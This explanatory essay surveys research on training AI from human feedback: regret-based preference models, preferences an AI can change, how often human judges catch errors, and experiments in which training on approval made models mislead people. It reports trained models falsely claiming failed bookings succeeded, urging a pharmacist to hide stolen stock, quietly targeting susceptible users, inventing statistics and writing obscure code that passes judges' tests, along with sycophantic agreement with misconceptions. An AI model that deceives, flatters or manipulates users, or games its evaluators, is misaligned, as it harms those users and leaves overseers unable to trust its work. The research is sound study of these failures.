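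To find out which rule people follow, the researchers had them compare short stretches of driving in a simulated delivery game. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The subjects learned the rules and drove the van themselves before making any comparisons. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 subjects. Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice) was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to giving the actual choice a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively.

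The advantage is modest, and neither rule predicts individual choices well. But among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the stretch that left the van better placed. This is good evidence that people look ahead in a small game whose rules they know. Someone rating a chatbot's legal advice knows much less about what will follow. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model assumes people can recognise the best course, and that this assumption will hold less well where people lack expertise.

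### Foresight in a local rating

If judges rate by regret, judging one step at a time can be enough. The best step at every point has zero regret, so a model that always takes the step with the lowest regret follows the best policy. The model doesn't have to wait for the outcome, because the judge's rating already includes the expected outcome. In the spreadsheet example, a judge who knew the 40% and 90% figures would immediately prefer the question.

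Knox and colleagues use this to reinterpret how early chatbots were trained. If the votes reflect regret, what developers called a reward model actually estimated the advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring reply was the right way to use it. Setting γ = 0 then does no harm. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats human feedback as a comparison with what the model could have done, and bases a variant of direct preference optimisation on this. Proposals to train agents only on a judge's approval of their next step rely on the judge having the same kind of foresight.

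The developer must then use the ratings only to compare possible next steps. Suppose the user has sent the formula. Answering is worth 0.9, while asking another, needless question is worth 0.85 because it delays the answer by a turn. A model that picks the highest-rated step each time will answer, but one that maximizes the sum of these Q values over the conversation will keep asking, because each further question adds another 0.85.

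Adding up advantages would avoid this, since the needless question would score −0.05 and the answer 0. But votes don't determine where zero lies. If the reward model gave the best reply 0.3 at every turn, each needless question would earn 0.25 and the model would gain by never finishing. Knox and colleagues found this problem in simulations on 90 small grid tasks, where they compared taking the best-rated step with maximising the sum of the ratings. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, which method did better depended, as they had predicted, on whether the agent could collect a positive total by going round in a circle.

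*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how bad the result can be. A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or only want to be healthy, and a learner that sees the choice can confuse the means with the end. In the paper's main example, an agent waits in an ordinary state worth 0 until it gets a chance to move to a middle state worth −1. From there it can reach a goal worth M, and it then returns to the ordinary state.

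If M = 20 and the chance at each step is 1 in 15, a full round lasts 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step. A judge who rates each state by what it leads to would score the middle state about 16.8 above the ordinary state, and the goal about 18.9 above the ordinary state. An agent that always took the best-rated next step would move on to the goal. An agent that maximised its average rating over time would stay in the middle state forever, where it would be rated 16.8 per step but lose 1 per step in true reward, the worst possible result. Even if all the other ratings equalled the true rewards, any rating above 1.25 for the middle state would keep the agent there. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever an agent can reach the goal only rarely but can repeat the means as often as it likes, though their proof covers only this example.

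A judge's foresight also has to be accurate. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a judge who wants a robot to reach treasure on the right side of a grid. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers that it move left. A learning algorithm that has the correct layout, and treats her preference as based on it, will infer that she values the left edge for its own sake.

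They propose scoring a stretch by the rewards collected plus the judge's own estimate, correct or not, of what will follow. The learner fits the rewards and the estimates separately. They prove that this recovers the judge's goals even when her beliefs are false, given two assumptions about how people's choices relate to their goals. Unlike Lang and colleagues' method for partly hidden work, their method doesn't require the developer to know those beliefs beforehand. But a vote between two replies to the same prompt depends only on the sum of the reward and the estimate, so the vote can't reveal whether the estimate is wrong.

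Developers may be able to get judges to think further ahead by asking them to. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested ways of getting people to follow a chosen rule, such as regret, when making their choices. Training people in the rule and changing the wording of the question both moved their choices towards it, though the wording had a significant effect only in some settings. Judges still need the knowledge to make accurate predictions, which such instructions don't provide.

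### Preferences that the AI changes

In the cases so far, the user's goal stayed the same and the judge had to predict whether the user would achieve it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user whose goal changes. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might work better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up satisfied, but her earlier self would have found the assistant horrifying.

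Their model lets the reward function depend on the person's "cognitive state" (preferences, beliefs and emotions) and lets the AI's actions change that state. In their main example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. The original Bob would never want to see this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob would always want to see it.

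One option is to score each item by what Bob wants at the time, much as recommender systems learn from clicks. After three items the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system is rewarded for converting him.

Counting only his final view is worse still, because the initial −100 disappears and a single item is enough for conversion to score higher. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF for chatbots resembles this option, since the judge votes after reading the reply. A reply that wins the judge over by flattery or a tone of authority therefore gets a better rating. Later views are useful because people often know better afterwards, as when they have tried the advice, but this doesn't hold if the reply has misled them.

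Counting only Bob's earliest preferences stops the system from gaining when he changes his mind, but it can also hold him to his old views. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, then by this standard the system should keep him one, and bring him back if he drifts away. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial views could likewise encourage the unhealthy patterns of thought he came with. This option does not always prevent influence, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

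A developer could instead use the preference that the person would hold after careful reflection, but someone has to decide which preference that is, and the ratings alone aren't enough to identify it. Bob's ratings could equally come from a pupil who hates mathematics until a tutor gets him interested, and most people would side with that pupil's later view. Maximising the right preference is fine if the developer chooses it, but Carroll and colleagues regard the choice as hard in complex settings.

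A more cautious rule is to act only in ways that every version of the person would prefer to the AI doing nothing. This rules out harm by any version's standards, but in Bob's case it leaves doing nothing as the only option. The rule could also stop a tutor or therapist from doing useful work that the person at first resists.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan a slow campaign of persuasion, and it may not find converting Bob worth the initial sacrifice. But it will choose clickbait, which gets a good response now and loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid it.

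Carroll and colleagues built their examples by hand, with the preferences and their changes fully known. The examples prove that each of these rules can fail or become too cautious to be useful, but they don't show how often that happens with real users. They also show a limit to foresight, because a judge who predicts exactly how Bob will change still needs to know whether to satisfy his earlier preferences or his later ones.

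### Whether users would notice

Bad results eventually correct the ratings if users find out soon enough that advice has failed and rate the model accordingly. In the spreadsheet example, 60% of guesses fail. Suppose users discover a share f of these failures before rating the reply, and give those replies 0 instead of 0.8. The guess then averages 0.8 × (1 − 0.6f), which is below the question's 0.5 only when f exceeds 62.5%. Users would probably discover that many bad formulas, since they can try a formula immediately. They would discover far fewer errors in pension advice before rating it. And if the advice has changed what they want, as with Bob, they may never regard the result as bad.

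The user's reaction must also be traceable to the output that caused it. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025) contrast clicks with subscription renewals. A video service can attribute a click to one list of recommendations, but it observes renewals once a month, after many lists. They note that a policy can be perfect by the short-term measure but substantially worse by the long-term one.

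Tracing small effects takes a lot of data. Suppose a certain kind of bad reply lowers the renewal rate from 90% to 89.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 1.4 million subscribers in each of two groups. If the same replies lowered the share of thumbs up from 60% to 50%, about 400 ratings in each group would be enough. Even with the larger experiment, the developer could only trace the loss to one version of the model and would need further comparisons to find the replies responsible.

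Rastogi and colleagues train a small family of policies on short-term feedback, which is plentiful, and then use scarce long-term feedback to choose among them, for instance by setting how strongly to demote suspected clickbait. In a constructed example with 50 adjustable numbers, short-term data was enough to set 49 of them well. Long-term data was needed to correct only one, which reduced the amount required by about 98%. The reduction depends on short-term ratings already being nearly right, and it shrinks as the policy with the best short-term ratings moves further from the one that is best in the long run.

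## Experiments on how well people find errors

The theory describes what training does with judges' mistakes, but experiments are needed to measure how often people make them. In these experiments, judges assess outputs that researchers already know to be right or wrong. The researchers measure the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that judges reject, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of right outputs that they reject. The catch rate means little on its own, because a judge who rejects everything catches every error.

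### Confident errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers to look for errors in chatbot replies. The replies summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. The workers marked which of seven kinds of error each reply contained, including factual mistakes, contradictions and refusals to answer. The researchers told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

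The researchers varied the tone of the replies with a hidden instruction to sound either uncertain or authoritative. They also checked about 60 replies in each tone themselves to estimate how many contained errors. The figures below are for factual errors and exclude refusals.

| Tone | Wrong, by the researchers' count | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
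| Hesitant | 12.5% | 7.1% | 57% |
| Normal | 20.3% | 4.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 24.6% | 2.2% | 9% |

Hosking and colleagues give only these overall rates, so the last column is calculated as if every reply the workers marked was wrong. If some of the marks were false alarms, the workers caught even fewer errors.

The workers also found the most errors in the hesitant replies. The researchers found the fewest there, perhaps because those replies tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers found only about 6 to 15 errors in each of the three tones, so the true ranking is uncertain, but the gap between their counts and the workers' is too large to be explained by these small numbers.

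Workers earned 60 pence for each pair of replies they checked, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Overall ratings only weakly reflected factual errors. When other workers scored replies from 1 to 5 by their own standards, a refusal lowered the score far more than a factual mistake did. Scores tracked errors more closely when workers had to look for specific errors first. This change is easy to make, but it only helps with errors that workers notice. Workers' overall impression of a reply also affected their error checks. They marked more factual errors in a reply when they saw it with the wrong question, even though the question doesn't affect whether a statement is true.

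These models were from 2023, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. But later work also found that tone matters. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people put more trust in answers that are longer or use confident phrases, even if the longer answers are less accurate.

### Agreeable errors

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) tested whether people prefer a correction to a convincing reply that agrees with a mistake. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for comment. One reply explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed. To make the agreeing reply persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward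 model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access.

The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that the model Claude 2 had rated as more likely to be true. One of the hardest was the claim that every non-constant polynomial has a real root. A worker who had forgotten the relevant mathematics would have had to choose the explanation that sounded better.

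The reward model used in training Claude 2 scored replies that agreed with a misconception higher than corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

This was a demanding test, because few ordinary replies are chosen as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. It was also one-sided, because the user was meant to be wrong in every case. A judge who always chose the reply that disagreed with the user would have got a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't measure the false alarm rate, which here means how often a judge prefers an unjustified correction to justified agreement.

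Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 choices from Anthropic's published preference data. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. People were also more likely to choose truthful replies.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) returns to this question with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. In three sets of human choices, the replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. Many votes for agreeable replies may therefore be correct. The pressure towards flattery seems to depend on the subject, the user and how the developer collects the votes.

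### Experts checking an AI's verdicts

The crowdworkers in these experiments had little time or knowledge, whereas *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested people with teaching experience. Its AI judge scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing, and gives reasons. Twelve experts watched 12 videos and gave their own scores on ten of these criteria. They then saw the AI's verdicts, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could change their own scores.

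Dong and colleagues had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors. Their main analysis used 26 planted errors, which gave the experts 312 chances in total to catch one. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught the error in 44% of those cases. The experts also gave a 1 or 2 to 10% of the AI's correct verdicts.

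The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They noticed undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%). Some of the misses may have been reasonable disagreements. The experts' own first scores differed from the reference score by 0.87 points on average, so an altered verdict could be close to what an expert already thought.

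Experts changed their own scores in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, compared with 17% of the cases where the AI was right. They may still have noticed the errors, since keeping one's own score is a sensible response to a bad verdict. Only 17% of the changes they made in the planted-error cases moved towards the false score. The experts had an advantage over a judge who starts by reading a finished output, because they had already formed an opinion to compare with the AI's.

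Dong and colleagues suggest treating an expert's disagreement as a reason for further review. A developer would need to record the disagreement separately, because the changes in the experts' scores show little about which errors they noticed.

### How many approved outputs are wrong

The EduPanel rates can illustrate how often approved outputs are wrong. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and a judge catches errors at the experts' rate. The judge rejects 88 of the wrong outputs and approves 112. Of the 800 right outputs, the judge rejects 80 and approves 720. Of the 832 approved outputs, 112, or about 13.5%, are wrong. Of the 168 rejected outputs, 80, or nearly half, are right.

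In general, if w is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of approved outputs that are wrong is

w(1 − c) / (w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)).

If 5% of a model's outputs are wrong (w = 0.05), about 3% of the outputs the judge approves are wrong. If half are wrong (w = 0.5), 38% of the outputs the same judge approves are wrong. A developer therefore can't tell how reliable approved outputs are without also knowing how often the model makes mistakes.

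Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one way to improve a reward model. This works when most people can tell which reply is right. But when judges vote independently and each misses more than half of the errors, the majority misses even more. With three judges at the EduPanel rates, a majority vote lowers the catch rate from 44% to 41%. False alarms fall to about 3%, but 13.2% of approved outputs are still wrong. With a very large panel of such judges, the majority would approve almost everything, and the share of approved outputs that are wrong would go back up to 20%.

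A stricter rule would reject an output if any of the three judges objected. The panel would then catch 82% of errors, and under 6% of approved outputs would be wrong, but it would also reject 27% of correct outputs. These figures assume that judges miss errors independently, but people with similar training often have the same gaps in their knowledge.

### Judges who have worked on the same problem

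*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used unusually well-prepared judges. The study took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an AI agent, which had six days to write its own paper. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions while writing the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

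They gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In one paper, the agent looked for a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. It tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a huge leap. He also recognised that the paper largely repeated two earlier papers. A reader who didn't know the alternatives or the earlier work might have accepted the carefully documented negative result as new.

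The other paper was about the personas that language models adopt. David Africa, who reviewed it, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the character traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular. He also noted that the approach under study was no better than its rival at equal capacity, which left little reason to care about the result.

AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But they listed the most serious ones alongside many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The experts' knowledge mainly helped them decide which faults were fatal. A less informed reader with the same list of objections might well think a few more caveats would fix the paper.

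The two papers both deserved rejection, so they cannot provide a catch rate or a false alarm rate. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. To find out whether such reviewers also recognise good work, Kirgis and colleagues would need some AI-written papers that deserve acceptance.

Ordinary expert review is less thorough. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, but at least one committee was wrong in each disagreement.

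### Why judges miss errors

Too little time is the simplest cause of missed errors and the easiest to fix with money. Hosking and colleagues paid workers 60 pence a pair, so a worker who spent ten minutes on each pair looking up every claim would have earned £3.60 an hour. Paying by the hour would remove this incentive to hurry. But none of the experiments above compared judges who had different amounts of time, so they don't show how many more errors judges would find if they had longer.

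Long sessions can also make judges worse. Oliveira and colleagues had three evaluators assess answers from four chatbots over three rounds, and two analysts repeated the assessments. As the work became denser, the evaluators relied more on how an answer looked. The researchers eventually cut the number of questions and replaced detailed rating scales with a simpler search for errors. A developer with extra time would probably gain more by giving each judge fewer outputs than by running longer sessions.

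A lack of expertise is harder to fix. One video in the EduPanel study wrongly placed DNA replication in prophase I, a stage of the cell division called meiosis, when it happens earlier. The AI judge detected the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they didn't know enough to judge. The experts had experience in teaching, but not necessarily in biology, so watching the video again would probably not have helped.

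A developer can hire experts if it knows which kind it needs. A biologist would probably have caught the meiosis error, but somebody would first have had to realise that the video needed a biologist to check it. Judges like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study are even scarcer, since they had already worked on the same unpublished question and each review took days. If a model tackled a problem nobody had studied, no such judges would exist.

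When judges miss errors because they lack information, they need to be shown more. Sharma and colleagues deliberately withheld internet access, and many of the misconceptions in their study would be easy to look up. In other cases, the missing information is in the logs of the model's work. Kirgis and colleagues read agents' logs and found that one agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but had stopped after five hours and tested only one. A finished paper might not mention this, in which case judges without the logs could miss it even with unlimited time, and paying them more would not help.

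The last cause is persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes.

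The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could produce. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and came almost immediately. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared.

This experiment measured changes of opinion on questions without an agreed answer, so it can't show how many errors people missed, and the information may have justified those changes. But the result suggests why long, detailed outputs are difficult to judge. A judge has over five times as much to check in a 294-word reply as in a 54-word one, and each additional claim also makes the case look stronger.

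Oliveira and colleagues saw something similar in people who were looking for faults. In the last round, the researchers asked the chatbots about things that didn't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly said that there was no such charter, but then listed changes connected with it. None of the three evaluators reported the problem, although they knew the purpose of the study. Throughout the rounds, evaluators tended to take length and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant. All the participants came from the research team, and the study doesn't report what share of errors they caught, so it can't show how common this mistake is.

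More time would help judges handle the volume of information if they used it to check claims one by one. It would help less with the effect of tone, because a confident sentence sounds just as confident on a second reading. Developers could also limit the length of outputs, remove stylistic differences before judging, or give judges critiques written by another AI.

### Planted and natural errors

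Researchers who plant errors know exactly what the judges should find, but they also choose which errors to test. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video itself. They dropped 8 of their 34 altered scores because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required outside knowledge. The 44% catch rate therefore applies to fairly large errors that the experts had the means to find, and doesn't directly measure how often people catch errors like the one in the meiosis video.

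A model's natural errors are likely to include more of the second kind. A model may repeat a misconception that its judges share, or make a mistake in a subject that none of them knows. Training on judges' votes does nothing to discourage the errors they overlook, so a catch rate measured on planted errors before training may overstate the share of errors that judges would catch afterwards.

Researchers also can't use planted errors to measure how often a model is wrong, because they decide how many to plant. The 20% in the calculation above would have to come from a careful check of the model's ordinary outputs, like the one Hosking and colleagues did themselves. But if the researchers miss an error too, they count the output as correct. If the AI judge had overlooked the mistake about meiosis, the study would probably have recorded the video's explanation as correct.

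## Experiments that train models on approval

The studies of error-finding used outputs from models that were not being trained on the judges' verdicts. Training on verdicts can change the errors a model makes, because it rewards any error that judges mistake for good work. Wen and colleagues measured this by having people judge a model's work before and after RLHF.

### A test with human judges

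The experiments used two tasks with known right answers. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). In this version, the model chose between two answers to a question about the passage and wrote an argument for its choice. APPS is a set of programming problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

The researchers used Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, each with seven billion parameters. For the questions, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one predicted the verdicts that people in an earlier study of AI debate gave on arguments about questions of this kind. The general one predicted votes from ChatbotArena.

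No large set of human verdicts existed for the programs. In a pilot study, the judges mostly checked a program by writing simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the training reward used only the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between the judges themselves and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and the verdicts.

Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python well judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the original model or the trained one.

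| Training signal | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The error rate covers all outputs, while the researchers calculated the false positive rate only on problems that both the original and the trained model got wrong.

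The first two columns together show how the extra approval was split between right and wrong outputs. Approving another wrong output raises both approval and the error rate, while approving another right one raises approval and lowers the error rate. If correctness stayed exactly the same, the rise in approved wrong outputs is therefore half the sum of the two changes, and the rise in approved right outputs is half the difference. For the programs, this gives a rise of (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 points, for wrong outputs and almost no change for right ones. With the general reward model, wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific one, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approved right answers fell by 4.8. Those judges ended up with an error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

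The judges took at least as much care with the trained model's work as with the other model's. They used the full three minutes on each question, whichever model had answered it, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the training signal, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. But only ten people judged the programs, and the rise in their error rates barely reached the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.049).

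### How the wrong outputs changed

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One defended answer A at the start and answer B by the end. Others used invented evidence that had little to do with the question. The trained model also invented evidence, but the evidence was more convincing and the arguments were more coherent. It made up statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the judge gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. It also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which made checking against the passage less useful.

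The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that a judge wrote, whereas the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five. The trained model made fewer of the mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on their tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the original model's passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. The judge found the mistake in the original model's program because it was in a short, clearly separated function, but the trained model's program passed every test the judge tried.

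Nobody had rewarded the model for being obscure or for inventing statistics. To check that the imperfect rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge 160 problems. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had under the imperfect rewards, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the model had learned to choose better answers but not to argue for them, so judges often said they were unsure, which counted as not approving. A developer who looked only at approval would have preferred the models trained on imperfect rewards, even though their correctness had barely improved.

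The researchers also tried to catch the wrong programs by examining the model's internal activity while it processed them. They adapted a detector that works almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt, but it did little better than chance on these programs. Results from models deliberately trained to misbehave may therefore be a poor guide to detecting faults that arise as a side effect of training on approval.

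### The dispute over the reading test

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the earlier paper's code and tried to reproduce its results. They found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to answer the question in about 88% of cases. The reward models' input did not include any of the passage.

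This leaves very little room for correctness to improve. A model that answered the other 12% perfectly and guessed the rest would be right about 56% of the time, and the original model was already right about 52% of the time. The ceiling could be a little higher, because part of a passage might sometimes support a better guess. The reward model also could not compare an argument with the passage, so it could only score how good the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training with the general reward model, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

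The researchers then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can't read texts that long. They also had the model reason before answering, and their prompt for the reward model used marks showing which quotations really came from the passage. With these changes, the reward model's score rose together with the correctness of the answers, which went from 49% to 72%.

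A further run used the newer model and the new prompts, but with the passages cut again and hidden from the reward model. Correctness stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the difference in what the model learned. But correctness did not fall as the score rose, whereas in the original set-up it had. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing information, but this run suggests that the older model or its prompts also contributed.

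The rerun left out the human part of the experiment, so nobody knows whether people would have found the repaired model's wrong answers more convincing than before. A model that is right 72% of the time can still argue more persuasively for its wrong answers. The rerun also covered only one of the three training signals.

In a reply published with the original post of the critique, Wen and colleagues argued that they had never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to read a long text. They accepted that the leading laboratories could probably afford to train on full passages but thought that many other companies could not.

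Studying judges who can't check an answer is reasonable. Cutting the passage for the model being trained is harder to defend as an imitation of normal practice, because a developer would try to avoid training a model on questions it can't answer. The paper described the training as standard and didn't mention the cuts. Its question-answering results are best read as showing what happens when a model can't find the right answer and the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training then improves the model's arguments, and people who have the passage but only three minutes to use it approve more wrong answers.

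The programming result has fewer problems of this kind. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the model could read the rest in full. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suggest may have encouraged denser, less readable code, though they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. A more important limitation is that the reward was too simple. Real reward models learn from many judges and many kinds of output, but this one gave the maximum reward to any program that passed two easy tests. The experiment shows that a model trained to pass a typical judge's checks writes programs that also mislead real judges, but a developer could easily have made the reward much stricter by using more tests.

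### Thumbs up from simulated users

A chatbot's users rate advice about their own lives, whereas paid judges usually see outputs written for somebody else. Users may rate advice highly because it is what they hoped to hear. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what a model learns from such ratings. Micah Carroll, who co-led the study, is also a critic of the reading test.

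Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and a second language model simulated the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, using the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then collected new conversations from the updated model and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. They started from a version that its developer had already trained to be safe and that behaved well in nearly all the situations.

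There were four kinds of situation:

- In the therapy conversations, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent anger, and many hoped the chatbot would approve of what they wanted to do.
- In the booking conversations, the model tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or show for the user, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see.
- In the advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation accordingly.
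- In the political conversations, users asked about a topic in a way that revealed their own opinion.

When all the simulated users gave ratings of this kind, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction, was considering selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the stock so nobody would notice. In the advice conversations, the model stopped mentioning drawbacks, and many more users went on to take the harmful action. In the political conversations, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

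The booking conversations resemble Lang and colleagues' example of deceptive inflation, an installer that hides its errors. Admitting that a booking had failed brought a low rating, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened, or asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A user who rated the conversation after arriving at the airport would presumably have rated the lie poorly, and training with hindsight relies on ratings given after the outcome is known.

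Williams and colleagues found the same rise in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Another training method gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Training on conversations of up to ten turns didn't produce noticeably more harm than training on one or two turns, but training on the longer conversations was unstable, so the result is weak evidence of what better methods would do.

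### Why 2% of users were enough

Many real people would rate a therapy chatbot higher for honesty than for encouraging a habit they know is bad. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into a susceptible group, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest, who rewarded sound advice. The model received background information that hinted at each user's group, for instance by describing the user as dependent on the chatbot or as able to make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

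The incentives make this result less surprising. In an invented example, susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 6, while other users rate encouragement 3 and honest advice 8. If a model has to treat everyone alike, encouragement earns a higher average rating than honest advice only when more than 62.5% of users are susceptible. A model that can tell the groups apart can raise its average rating by encouraging just the susceptible users, however few there are, because it can still give the others honest advice.

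The selection method probably helped as well. Only the top sixteenth of conversations (about 6%) became positive examples, so 2% of users could in principle supply almost a third of them if they gave the highest ratings.

The model can learn to target susceptible users without being told who they are. In one variation, the only difference between the groups was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the susceptible users even faster than before. In another, both groups opened the conversation in the same way, so the model had to infer the user's type from what came next. It targeted users less accurately in this variation, where 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, as were 20% of those with the others. Half of the users in both variations were susceptible, so these results don't show whether such faint signals would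 be enough if only 2% were.

Average ratings don't reveal this behaviour. In the invented example, with 2% of users susceptible, honest advice to everyone gets an average rating of 7.96 and targeted encouragement gets 8.02, so the developer sees a slight improvement. Reading a sample of conversations would help only if the sample were large enough. If the model misbehaves with all the susceptible users and nobody else, there is a 13% chance that 100 random conversations contain no example, and a reader who finds one or two may take them for isolated mistakes.

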